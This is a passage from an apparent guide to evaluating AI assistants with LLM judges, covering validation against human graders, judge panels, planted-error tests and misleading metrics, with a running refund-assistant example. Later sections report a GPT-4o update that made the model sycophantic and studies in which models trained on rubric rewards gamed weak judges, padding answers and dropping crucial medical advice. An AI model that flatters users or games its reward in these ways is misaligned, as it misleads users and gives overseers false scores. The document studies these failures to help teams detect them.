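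Running a weak judge on every reply adds little to the human labels. With the 100 human labels alone, the margin of error is plus or minus 8.7 points. Adding this judge's 2,000 verdicts reduces it to 7.7, about the same as adding 30 human labels. If the judge disagreed with people on 5 replies in 100 instead of 15, its verdicts would reduce the margin to about 5 points, equivalent to more than 200 extra labels.

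Neither method changes individual verdicts. *LLM-Rubric*, a 2024 paper by Helia Hashemi and colleagues, also tried to correct individual scores. An LLM answered nine questions about a conversation, giving a probability for each possible answer. A small neural network, trained on human labels, then used those probabilities to predict what each grader would say. The network's typical error in predicting overall satisfaction, on a scale from 1 to 4, was under half a point, about half that of the unadjusted LLM. Hashemi and colleagues assumed that graders differ, so they fitted the judge to each grader instead of to the average.

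### Could the judge stand in for a grader?

Sensitivity and specificity don't set a standard for when a judge is good enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes, as the standard, that the judge should represent the group of graders about as well as one of the graders does.

1. At least three graders label the same random sample, usually 50 to 100 items, and the judge labels it too.
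2. The team sets one grader aside.
3. For each item, it calculates the share of the remaining graders who agree with the judge, and the share who agree with the grader it set aside.
4. It counts how often the judge did at least as well as she did, and how often she did at least as well as the judge. A tie counts for both.
5. It tests whether the judge's count, as a share of items, is significantly higher than hers minus an allowance. The allowance reflects the cost of human labor: 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled graders and 0.2 for experts.
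6. It repeats this for every grader, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose the judge and the first grader give the same verdict on 88 of 100 replies, which all count as ties. On the other 12, her colleagues agree with her five times, agree with the judge five times and split twice. Ties and splits count for both, so each has a share of 0.95. With an allowance of 0.15, the judge wins comfortably.

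The allowance is generous when failures are rare. Suppose all three graders fail the same 8 replies out of 100 and pass the rest, and the judge marks every reply as a pass without reading it. The judge ties on 92 replies and loses on 8, so its share is 0.92, against 1.00 for each grader. That is within the allowance by a statistically significant margin for each grader, so the judge passes the test. Calderon and colleagues describe a variant for imbalanced labels, which a team whose product mostly works would need.

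They applied the standard test to six models from 2024 on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some prompt. The exception was Zheng and colleagues' dataset of votes on chatbot answers, the benchmark that had first made LLM judges look as good as human ones.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removed the requirement that the same people label every item, which few teams can meet. The test draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the LLM's, and checks whether the panel's agreement falls, repeating this over many random resamples of the items. By default, it tolerates a 10 percent rise in disagreement. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, so the judge that passes everything would fail. In the example above, that judge would lower the panel's alpha from 1 to about 0.47.

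Omar and colleagues ran 18 recent models on 20 datasets, and judges passed in 71 of 201 pairings. The task mattered more than the model. Every judge passed when judging the sentiment of restaurant reviews, and none passed when judging persuasiveness. The count rises to 95 if each judge uses the prompt that worked best for it, but that again means choosing the prompt on the test items. The test worked as intended on one dataset that had known correct answers. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. Omar and colleagues advise against running the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because a pass would show only that one near-random grader can replace another.

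In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) applied the original test to a harder task, grading exam essays in German law. Five reviewers graded 45 solutions, three reviewers to each, without knowing who or what had written them. On a 100-point scale, the average grade from the main judge, GPT-5.4-mini, was within 0.01 points of the reviewers' average, but its grade for a typical solution was 10.8 points off. On solutions that people had written, alone or with AI help, it beat three of the five reviewers, which was enough to pass. Claude Opus 4.7 also passed, and four other judges failed.

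None of the six judges beat any reviewer on the LLM-written solutions, which is a problem because the benchmark exists to grade LLMs. But the evidence is weak, since each reviewer had graded only about nine of those solutions, too few for the test to find much. The passes are just as uncertain. Nagl and colleagues report that the interval around the main judge's 60 percent win rate runs from 15 to 95 percent. The judge's correlation with the reviewers was also lower on the LLM-written solutions, 0.64 against 0.76. Some of the drop is therefore probably real, and a judge validated on text from one kind of writer may not be valid for another.

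### How well judges match people now

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), the widest recent survey, reviewed 134 studies. Ten reported kappa between a judge and human experts in a form that the review could compare, with a median of 0.78 and a range of 0.59 to 0.88. That median would be a good result for many human teams, but it comes from only ten studies, and teams whose judge did badly had less reason to publish. Thirteen studies that reported raw agreement had a median of 0.83, with 0.89 for checks of single facts in hospital records and 0.73 for replies to people seeking counseling.

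The choice of human standard can change these figures more than the choice of judge. In one study in the review, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83 percent of the time but with the majority only 51 percent of the time. Matching at least one expert is easy when the experts disagree, because either verdict counts as right.

A judge with a good overall figure can also be hardly usable on one criterion. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) tested judges on replies to users who show signs of psychosis. They turned 16 clinical case descriptions into messages, collected replies from four chatbots, and had two people answer seven yes/no questions about each of the 64 replies. The raters' kappa with each other was 0.80, and they then settled their differences. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a kappa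 of 0.75 with the agreed labels, and a majority vote of three judges had 0.74.

The three-judge vote's agreement with the human labels varied by criterion, from a kappa of 0.97 to 0.34. It was highest on whether a reply failed to suggest professional help, which can be checked by looking for a sentence that does so. It was lowest on whether a reply encouraged or embellished the delusion, which is arguably where a chatbot does the most damage. One user believed that hostile forces were after his powers, and the reply advised him to put up a protective barrier. A developer who saw only the overall kappa of 0.74 might trust the judge to catch such replies. That figure also pools questions with very different rates of "yes", which can raise kappa by itself. The separate figures are rough, with only 64 replies per criterion, and part of the low figure may come from the labels, because the raters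 had guidance from clinicians but no clinical training. Even so, the gap between criteria is too wide to ignore.

### Can judges check one another?

Human labels are the expensive part of checking an LLM judge, so it would be convenient if a panel of LLM judges could supply the standard instead. Judges from different companies may be right when they agree, and the rubric may be unclear when they don't.

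Han and Kim tested the second idea in October 2026. Their five judges were three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The judges scored news summaries from SummEval, medical replies from HealthBench, and chatbot dialogues. All three benchmarks came with human scores, which Han and Kim used only to evaluate the outcome, not in the editing. They fixed their hypotheses beforehand and made 129,770 judge requests, which cost about $237.

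The procedure breaks a rubric into small clauses, has every judge apply them to a practice set, and ranks the clauses by how often pairs of judges disagree. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, then rewrites the most contested clauses using the judges' reasons and, where available, examples of a clear pass and a clear fail. Because any editing might help, the editor also rewrites an equal number of other clauses in the same way to produce a control version of the rubric.

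On SummEval, clarifying the contested clauses raised agreement among the LLM judges from an alpha of 0.577 to 0.646. Control edits barely changed it, so disagreement among judges does identify clauses they read differently. But agreement with the human experts did not detectably change (estimated change −0.007, interval −0.037 to 0.021). On the other two benchmarks, neither kind of agreement rose enough to meet the preset criteria.

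The control rubric even came closer to people than the clarified one on all three benchmarks, though each difference could be chance. Han and Kim's explanation is that the editor cannot know which reading the human experts had in mind, so when it resolves an ambiguity, it can commit all five judges to the wrong reading. For example, if "within 30 days" confuses the retailer's judges and the editor adds "of the order date", the judges will now agree, but they will all fail the reply "April 2".

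The study is limited because three of the five judges and the editor come from one company, each clause got a single edit, and only 15 percent of the scored HealthBench items used an edited criterion. The study also found a more basic error, in which a judge's verdict contradicted its explanation. One HealthBench criterion is met only if the reply asks no follow-up questions. Given a reply made up entirely of questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the reply failed the criterion, but then marked it as met. A retailer with a criterion such as "Does not ask for information that the customer has already given" should check that the judge's verdicts match its explanations.

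Mukherjee and colleagues looked at the first idea, that agreement among judges is a sign that they are right. The table gives their correlations, each between one scorer and another:

| Criterion | Judges with judges | People with people | Judges with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

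On the first two criteria, the judges agreed with one another about as well as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58 and 66 percent as high. The judges shared a standard that differed from the human one. Adding more judges moved the panel's average toward that shared standard, which doesn't correct a bias they all have. In Reese and colleagues' study, too, the vote of three judges was no better than the best judge alone.

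The judges came close to people on task quality, reaching 88 percent of the human level. Mukherjee and colleagues class only this criterion as verifiable, since it asks whether an answer meets the task's stated requirements. The result fits the pattern in the medical studies, but it covers a single criterion, and several of the judges, including GPT-4, are old. Even on task quality, the judges agreed with one another more than with people, so their agreement with one another would have overstated how well they matched people.

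*CalibratedRubric* offers contrary evidence, because its filter for contested criteria brought scores closer to human labels on one dataset. The result may differ from Han and Kim's because the filter drops contested criteria instead of rewriting them. Rewriting a criterion means choosing one reading, which may be wrong. Dropping it avoids that choice, but the score then no longer covers that quality. At the retailer, the judges would probably disagree most about "Acknowledges the customer's trouble". Dropping that criterion would raise agreement with people without improving any judge, and the team would no longer be measuring whether its assistant is cold.

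A panel of judges can sensibly be used to decide what humans should review. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement between judges to find ambiguous clauses, and using a small set of human labels, or the original instructions, to settle what those clauses mean. The retailer can do the same with replies by sending its graders the ones on which the judges disagree. It still needs to send them a random sample of the replies on which the judges agree, because an error that all the judges share will only show up there.

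### Tests with known changes

The specificity estimate was so uncertain because bad replies are scarce. A team can create more by taking a reply that passed and changing one thing so that it should fail.

Chen and colleagues built such a test for scientific claims, asking judges whether a sentence claims more than its evidence supports. Some edits made the claim cover more cases, for example by extending a finding from one river basin to all basins. Others made it more certain, for example by deleting "may". A third group changed only the formatting, tone or word order. Three people checked every pair without knowing which sentence had been edited. This check was necessary, because they confirmed only 246 of the 288 edits meant to change the meaning. They could not agree on whether added padding or elaboration changed the meaning, so Chen and colleagues dropped both kinds of edit.

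The judges' low score for responsiveness hides a difference between the two kinds of meaningful edit. The judges changed their verdict 44.5 percent of the time when an edit extended a claim to a new domain, but only 21 percent of the time when it removed a hedge. People were about equally clear on both kinds. A comparison with human labels on ordinary sentences might not have revealed this difference, because few ordinary pairs differ by one word.

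The retailer can write pairs like these in an afternoon:

| Original | Edited | The verdict should |
|---|---|---|
| "You can return it until April 2" | "You can return it until April 20" | Change |
| "You can return it until April 2" | "Mail it back by the second of April" | Stay |
| "I've asked our staff to issue your refund" | "I've issued your refund" | Change, if the log shows no refund |

If the judge catches 48 of 50 planted date errors, that is good evidence that it reads dates. But the 0.96 should not go into the correction formula, because specificity there refers to the mixture of errors the assistant really makes, and planted errors may be easier or harder to catch. They were harder in the healthcare review, where Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 with human experts when it checked ordinary medical concepts and 0.24 when the concepts had been altered.

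### When to validate again

A validation result holds for one judge, one rubric and one sort of output. What the team has to redo depends on which of them changed:

| Change | What the team can keep | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| New judge model or prompt | All the human labels | Run the new judge on held-out replies |
| New wording of a criterion | Labels for the other criteria | Regrade that criterion, then run the judge again |
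| New behavior in the assistant | The rubric and the judge's prompt | Label fresh replies from the new version |

The step in the first row takes little effort, so there is little reason to skip it, especially since the same rubric edit helped one judge and hurt another in the essay study by Huynh and colleagues. The held-out replies become a less reliable test with repeated use. If the team tries ten new models on them and keeps the best, it has selected on those labels, and the winner's score is too high for the same reason the best prompt's score is.

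The case in the third row costs the most, and teams are most likely to forget it because the judge hasn't changed. The clearest trigger is a new ability. If the assistant starts offering exchanges, nobody has tested the judge on wrong exchanges, so its specificity on those is unknown. Smaller changes are harder to notice, so it helps to have graders label a few dozen random replies every week, even when nobody has announced a new version.

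A provider may also update a model without changing its name. The retailer can check for this by running the judge on the same 50 replies each week and counting the verdicts that change. It first needs to know how many verdicts change when the model stays the same. When Han and Kim scored the same SummEval items three times, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave different scores in about 2 percent of the comparisons between runs, and GPT-6 Luna in about 25 percent. Twelve changed scores out of 50 would therefore be unusual for Claude Haiku 4.5 but normal for GPT-6 Luna.

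## How a badly chosen metric misleads a team

Suppose the retailer's graders agree with one another, and its LLM judge gives the verdicts that they would give. The team compares a new version of the assistant with the old one by averaging its four original criteria:

| Criterion | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| States the correct refund deadline | 95% | 88% |
| Tells the customer how to start the return | 90% | 92% |
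| Claims no action that the assistant did not take | 99% | 99% |
| Acknowledges the customer's trouble | 60% | 85% |
| Average | 86% | 91% |

The team is about to release a worse assistant, even though the average has risen by five points and every verdict behind it is correct. Out of every 100 customers, 12 now fail to get the right deadline, up from 5, and some of them will lose their refunds.

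A metric can therefore be reliable, match human graders and still reward the wrong changes. Agreement with graders shows that the judge applies the rubric as people do. It doesn't show that a reply with a higher score does more for the customer. What this average lacks is criterion validity, which means how well a score predicts the outside result it is meant to stand for. (In this phrase, "criterion" means the outside result, not a line in a rubric.)

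Four flaws can cause the problem, each shown here with a metric that the retailer might adopt:

| Flaw | Metric | Change that it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| It leaves something out | Share of chats that end without help from staff | Making staff harder to reach |
| It averages what matters with what does not | Mean of the four criteria | Warmer replies with more wrong deadlines |
| It tests only one side of a behavior | Share of hard cases that the assistant hands to staff | Handing over every case |
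| People or a training process game it once it becomes a target | "The reply mentions the specific problem" | Opening every reply by repeating the customer's message |

Gaming of this kind illustrates Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about Britain's experience with monetary policy. A metric's omissions, bad averages and one-sided tests exist from the day a team writes it, but they do little harm until someone acts on the score. Gaming then usually exploits these weaknesses.

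### Seven quality scores and 60 sales conversations

Researchers usually check scores for AI conversations against human opinion, and rarely against what happened afterward. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce*, compared such scores with sales at a large Chinese matchmaking platform, where parents sign up for their adult children and talk to a sales consultant. Most consultants are people, but the platform added an AI one in 2025. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, scored each conversation from 1 to 5 on seven dimensions.

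In a pilot on 14 conversations, all three deals came from human consultants, and none of the ten AI conversations led to a sale. Anything that distinguished the AI from the people therefore looked like a reason for losing the sale. The AI scored much higher than the people on remembering what the customer had said (3.70 against 2.60) and much lower on pacing, meaning the judgment of when to press on and when to pause (1.60 against 2.40). Better conversations seemed to sell less, because the 11 that ended without a deal had a higher average score (2.70) than the three that ended with one (2.48). The sampling made the comparison worse, because the researchers had picked the human conversations from completed sales and the AI ones for high engagement.

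Chen and colleagues then scored 60 other conversations, all by human consultants, using payment records to establish who had bought. Only 319 of 59,316 logged conversations had led to a verified purchase, so they deliberately oversampled these and compared 25 sales with 35 failures. The table shows Spearman's rho, a correlation between rankings, for each dimension and purchase:

| Dimension | Weight in the total | Correlation with purchase |
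|---|---|---|
| Finding out what the customer needs | 20% | 0.368 |
| Pacing | 20% | 0.354 |
| Empathy | 20% | 0.178 |
| Accuracy about the product | 10% | 0.156 |
| Handling objections | 15% | 0.143 |
| Consistency with the brand | 5% | 0.138 |
| Memory of the conversation | 10% | 0.018 |
| Weighted total | | 0.272 |

Higher totals now went with more sales, so the pilot's paradox came mostly from mixing people and AI. Of the seven dimensions, only needs and pacing had statistically significant correlations after correction for multiple testing, and each predicted purchases better than the total did. The paper calls this total "equal-weighted", although its weights ranged from 5 to 20 percent; with equal weights, the correlation was 0.230. New weights, with 40 percent on pacing and none on memory, raised the correlation to 0.351, which is still no better than pacing alone.

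Chen and colleagues attribute the total's weak correlation with purchases to unrelated scores diluting the useful ones. For example, if one score correlates at 0.37 with purchases, averaging it with an equally variable score that is unrelated to either purchases or the first score lowers the correlation to 0.37 ÷ √2, or 0.26. But the memory score explains little of the weak correlation here. A total that gave it no weight reached 0.302, compared with 0.291 for the original weights when calculated only from conversations with all seven scores.

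Overlap between the scores probably matters more, because overlapping scores add much less information to the total. If the seven scores were independent and had the correlations in the table, their equal average would correlate with purchases at about 0.5. The actual correlation was only 0.230, which implies that the scores correlate with one another at about 0.6. The judge may have based every score partly on one overall impression of the conversation, or good salespeople may be good at most things.

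The study has several weaknesses. With 60 conversations, the 95 percent interval for the needs score runs from about 0.13 to 0.57, and the one for memory from about −0.24 to 0.27. Nobody has tested whether the gap between the best dimensions and the total is larger than chance would produce. The 25 sales came from a set of 170 "golden" conversations, not all 319. If the platform chose that set as good examples, that alone would strengthen the link between quality and purchase.

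The new weights have only partly passed an independent test. Chen and colleagues designed the weights on the pilot and tested them on the 60 conversations, but they also used those 60 to decide which dimensions mattered. In another test, they fitted weights on three quarters of the data and tested them on the rest, and did this four times. The fitted weights averaged 0.294 and equal weights averaged 0.179. This difference is weak evidence because each test set had only 15 conversations and the results varied widely.

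Even a solid correlation would not show that better pacing causes sales. The judge read both sides of the conversation, and an eager customer explains her needs and rarely objects, which makes any consultant look skilled. Controlling for conversation length did not weaken the link with pacing, but the study could not control for how much the customer wanted to buy at the start. To separate the effect of pacing from the customer's initial interest, the paper proposes scoring only the opening of each conversation and checking whether that score predicts the sale.

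A purchase may also be the wrong goal. Some customers were elderly parents who bought on impulse late at night, and human consultants routinely claimed that time or places were running out. In half of the successful conversations the researchers examined, the customer lost trust after paying, and 43 percent mentioned a refund. Tuning a rubric to predict purchases could result in higher scores for pressuring customers. The retailer can choose an outcome more easily, because it can check whether customers received the refunds they were due and whether they had to come back about them.

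### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released a harmful update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, after most of the company's metrics had looked good. The update made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on April 25 and began withdrawing the update three days later.

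OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company ran before releasing a new model. Results on its test sets were generally good. In an A/B test, which compares the behavior of users given different versions, the small group with the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. No test measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the numbers and decided to launch.

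Part of the cause may be that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were both the basis of a new training reward in the update and one of the measures in the A/B test. A model that had learned to please users in the moment would naturally do well on a test that measured whether they were pleased. OpenAI also believes that the new reward and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. A forum post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

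This is OpenAI's account of its own mistake, and the company calls its view of the causes an early assessment. Each change had looked beneficial alone, and OpenAI has not shown how much each contributed. The testers also look wiser in hindsight than they may have seemed at the time, since testers probably find something slightly off in many updates that turn out to be fine. OpenAI doesn't say how often that happens. Still, a vague complaint from several experienced people is a reason to look for a problem that no metric covers. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking launches over behavior problems even when the A/B tests look good.

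### More searches and more revenue from worse results

Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had a similar problem long before LLMs. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which a bug gave some users very poor results. Distinct queries per user rose by over 10 percent, and revenue per user by over 30 percent. Bing's main long-term goals included increasing its share of all searches and its revenue per search, so the bug looked like a large improvement by those measures.

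People who don't find what they want search again, and advertisements look more attractive next to bad results. In the long run these users would leave for another search engine, but an experiment lasting a few weeks would not record that.

To find a better metric, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries in a month into three factors:

queries = users × (sessions ÷ users) × (queries ÷ sessions)

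A session here is a run of searches that ends after 30 minutes without activity. An experiment's design fixes the number of users in each group, so that number can't measure success. Queries per session are ambiguous, because people may search more when they are struggling and less when they give up. That leaves sessions per user, which should rise if people are satisfied and return. Bing made sessions per user a key part of its main metric, and the paper advises teams to seek revenue only where doing so doesn't lower such measures of engagement.

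Bing's metric rests on the assumption that satisfied people search more often. That is plausible for a search engine but would be wrong for the retailer, because a customer who contacts the refund assistant three times probably has a refund that hasn't been resolved. If the retailer copied the metric, it would reward an assistant for leaving refunds unfinished.

### Translation rankings that changed with the raters

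Human ratings can also be a badly chosen metric. WMT, an annual conference on machine translation, has long ranked translation systems by human scores. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues had professional translators regrade entries from the 2020 contest. The translators marked each error and labeled its type and severity instead of giving an overall score. A major error took 5 points off the score, most minor errors took off 1, and a minor punctuation error took off 0.1.

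The rankings changed a great deal. The table shows four of the Chinese-to-English entries, with 1 as the best rank. The official contest ranked nine entries and the other columns rank ten:

| Entry | Official contest | Crowd workers, 0–6 scale | Professionals, 0–6 scale | Professionals, marking errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human translation | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| VolcTrans | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| DiDi_NLP | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
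| THUNLP | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 |

The official scores for this language pair came from crowd workers, who compared each output with a reference translation and ranked a professional human translation last. For English to German, the official raters were researchers and translators, who also ranked one human translation last of ten. That translation paraphrased an existing one as freely as possible, and the professionals ranked it third. Freitag and colleagues infer that less expert raters prefer literal translations, which are easier to check.

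The table suggests that expertise mattered more for the ranking than error marking did, although error marking gets much of the credit in the study's title and later reputation. Professionals who used a plain 0-to-6 scale ranked these entries in the same order as the error markers, while crowd workers on the same scale did not. Error marking still has the advantage of showing which mistakes a system makes. The official human scores had also distorted the assessment of automatic metrics, most of which agreed with the professionals better than those scores did. A team that trusted the official scores might have rejected a good metric because it disagreed with them.

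WMT later adopted a simpler form of error marking, in which annotators mark major and minor errors without naming their type and then give a score. The newest version shows several translations side by side. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested it on English-to-Japanese translations in *Contrastive ESA*. With three translations on the screen, annotators needed 54 seconds per passage instead of 78 and disagreed with one another somewhat less.

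By 2025, some systems in the contest produced several translations and used a quality metric to choose one, so a ranking based on similar metrics could favor them. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned of this in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, before the human results were in. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) reported that the system Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but professional annotators placed it considerably lower.

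### What user ratings measure

If a retailer asks its customers for ratings instead, those ratings will depend partly on what the customers expected. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* describes an experiment in which 162 people each worked with one of six models on three tasks, such as writing a message to a recruiter. Beforehand, each person saw a page that described the model accurately, made it look better than it was, or made it look worse. For example, some people who used GPT-3.5 read that they had GPT-5.

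People who had read the inflated description rated their model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 before using it, and those who had read the modest one rated it at 4.79. The gap narrowed with use but did not close. The quality of the finished work depended on the model people actually used, not on the description. How a person's opinion of the model changed could be predicted from whether it had met their expectations and how much their confidence in working with it had grown, but not from the quality of their work.

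Some of that link may come from the method, since the same people reported their expectations, confidence and opinions, and a cheerful person might answer all three generously. The paper also extends its conclusion to public leaderboards, which requires a larger inference. Voters on sites such as Chatbot Arena compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them, so a description of the model can't sway them in the same way. The result applies more directly to a company that asks customers to rate an assistant it has advertised. If the retailer announces a "much smarter" assistant in the week of its release, ratings could change because of the announcement, the assistant or both.

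### Models that learn the wording of a rubric

The clearest evidence of gaming comes from models trained with rubric scores as the reward. This training exposes weaknesses in a rubric much faster than editing prompts by hand does.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model on medical and science questions. One LLM judge supplied the reward, and a panel of three stronger judges graded the same answers by the same rubrics. At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge newly marked as satisfied and measured the share that all three panel judges rejected. With a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent on the medical questions. With a stronger training judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

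The panel's explanations fell into three groups of similar size. The judge gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion that asked for several things, when it only implied a required point, or when it was on the right topic but didn't make the required claim. At the retailer, a judge might likewise accept "Returns have a time limit, so please act soon" as a statement of the deadline. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a more extreme problem, vacuous credit, in which judges give high scores to reassurance or generic advice when the required content is entirely missing.

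A better judge solves only part of the problem. Strong judges that used the rubric preferred the model trained with the stronger judge to the untrained model, but strong judges without a rubric preferred the untrained one. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics mostly listed things to include and gave too little guidance on what to avoid.

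*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the problem to the way rubrics add up points. It describes a model trained on medical questions with a weighted sum of criteria as the reward. The model's score on the usual kind of rubric rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether an answer states clearly that the patient needs emergency care, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers also became four times as long. Told only "My baby has a fever", the model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

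The incentive was visible before any training, when the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and scored them again. Naming a specific item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless rewording could change it. Recommending a risky and unnecessary test did not lower the score, because no criterion ruled it out. A model could therefore leave out the most important advice and make up the lost points with easy additions.

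The researchers kept the criteria word for word but put them into groups that counted only if every criterion in the group held. This recovered about a third of the loss in the physicians' score, while cutting the answers by 42 percent recovered almost none of it. The gain from grouping supports the case against weighted sums, but it leaves most of the loss unexplained, so missing criteria may well be part of the cause. The researchers' full method, which also adds conditions under which a group fails, reached 36.8, still far below the untrained model's 54.1.

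The harm did not appear in every domain. In writing and dialogue, judges without a rubric preferred the trained model, and in science two judges disagreed. Both studies trained fairly small models and relied on LLM judges for their final scores. The same risk applies to a retailer that never trains a model. If its engineers try 50 prompts and keep the one with the highest score, they too are selecting for whatever the rubric rewards.

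### The case for a rough metric

Despite these cases, a critic could argue that a rough metric is better than none. Without one, a team waits for complaints, fixes one problem and doesn't notice that the fix has caused another. Anthropic describes such teams as "flying blind" because they can't tell a real decline from noise. For its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic first relied on feedback from staff and users, and later added tests for narrow qualities such as concision.

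Outcomes are also hard to use. On the matchmaking platform, about one conversation in 200 led to a purchase. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 percent would take about 86,000 conversations with each version, and the platform logged only 59,316 in about five months. By comparison, detecting a rise in a rubric's pass rate from 70 to 75 percent takes about 1,250 conversations with each version. Running an experiment for longer does not always help, since Kohavi and colleagues found that it did not make the estimated effect more precise for several of Bing's key metrics. Outcomes also depend on events outside the product, such as a warehouse losing the customer's parcel.

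The objection is right that a team shouldn't wait a year for outcome data before it starts counting wrong deadlines, since nobody needs a study to know that those are bad. A rough metric is also good enough for noticing when something breaks. It becomes dangerous when a team uses it repeatedly to choose between versions, because each choice favors versions that the metric wrongly scores highly. The more decisions depend on a score, the more evidence the team needs that the score tracks what the team wants.

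### Comparing scores with outcomes

The retailer can collect that evidence from records it already has. Suppose it takes 400 graded conversations and checks a month later which customers came back about the same refund. Of the customers whose request the graders had marked as settled, 8 percent came back, compared with 30 percent of the others. For "Acknowledges the customer's trouble", the figures are 12 and 13 percent, so only the criterion about settling the request predicts whether customers come back.

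The weak correlation is no reason to delete the warmth criterion, because the retailer may want its assistant to be kind whether or not kindness reduces repeat contacts. But the result does rule out letting gains in warmth cancel losses in accuracy, as the average of the four criteria did. A weak correlation can also come from a lack of variation. If the assistant almost never claims a refund that it did not issue, the criterion for false refund claims can't predict much, but a single false claim is still serious.

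The matchmaking pilot shows how such a comparison can go wrong. The retailer should compare conversations of the same kind, handled by the same version of the assistant, because a new version may also have received easier requests. If it changes its weights based on the results, it should test them on the following month's conversations. Before a major change, it can run an A/B test that measures the outcome itself, since a correlation in old conversations can't establish that raising a score will help anyone.

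### Giving each metric a counterpart

A counter-metric is a second measure that gets worse if a team improves the first one in the wrong way. For the retailer, some pairs might be:

| Metric | A wrong way to raise it | Counter-metric |
|---|---|---|
| Share of due refunds that the assistant issues | Refund everybody | Refunds outside the policy |
| Share of chats that end without help from staff | Hide the option to reach staff | Customers who phone within three days |
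| Acknowledges the customer's trouble | Apologize at length | Number of words before the answer |
| Thumbs-up ratings | Agree with everything | Share of invalid claims that it correctly refuses |

Anthropic wrote tests for when Claude should search the web and when it should not, and getting the balance right took many rounds of changes to the prompts and the tests.

A counter-metric matters only if it can stop a release. The matchmaking platform gave priority over its quality score to safety tests, including one on whether the AI recognized that a customer had said no. In the second round of testing, one version scored higher on quality, 2.99 against 2.91, but failed a safety test, so the platform approved the other.

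Pairing metrics helps only with failures that somebody has thought of. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, so it had no second metric that could have fallen when the thumbs-up ratings rose.

### Reading before believing a gain

People who read the replies can notice a problem that nobody has thought to measure. Anthropic does not take a score at face value until someone has examined the test and read some transcripts. Its examples show that scores can also be too low. On CORE-Bench, a test of AI agents, Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42 percent. A researcher then found several faults, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After corrections and with a less restrictive setup, the model scored 95 percent. In another case, the evaluation group METR found tasks that told agents to reach a stated score but passed only agents that exceeded it, which penalized models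 for following instructions.

When the retailer's score rises, the most useful replies to read are those that passed where the old reply to the same customer failed. Someone can pair 30 of them with the old replies, hide which is which, and ask a person who knows the returns desk to choose the reply she would rather send, without using the rubric. If she prefers the old replies even though the new ones passed, the rubric is missing something, as it was in the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues.

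A second judge can show where to look for grading errors. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a check in which a stronger judge from another model family grades the same answers as the training judge. The check tracks the share of criteria that the training judge accepts and the stronger one rejects. If that share rises along with the score, the model is probably learning to get the training judge's approval without meeting the criteria. The retailer can run the same check on each new prompt, although it will miss errors when both judges misread a vague criterion in the same way.

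The team can also test the metric before it starts improving anything, as the researchers did with the 300 medical cases. It takes 50 good replies and scores two altered versions of each, one with the deadline deleted and one with three sentences of sympathy added. With four equal weights, deleting the deadline lowers the score by a quarter of the total, and adding sympathy can raise it by the same amount if the original reply had none. The retailer could have spent an afternoon on this test and would have found the problem with its average before comparing the two versions.
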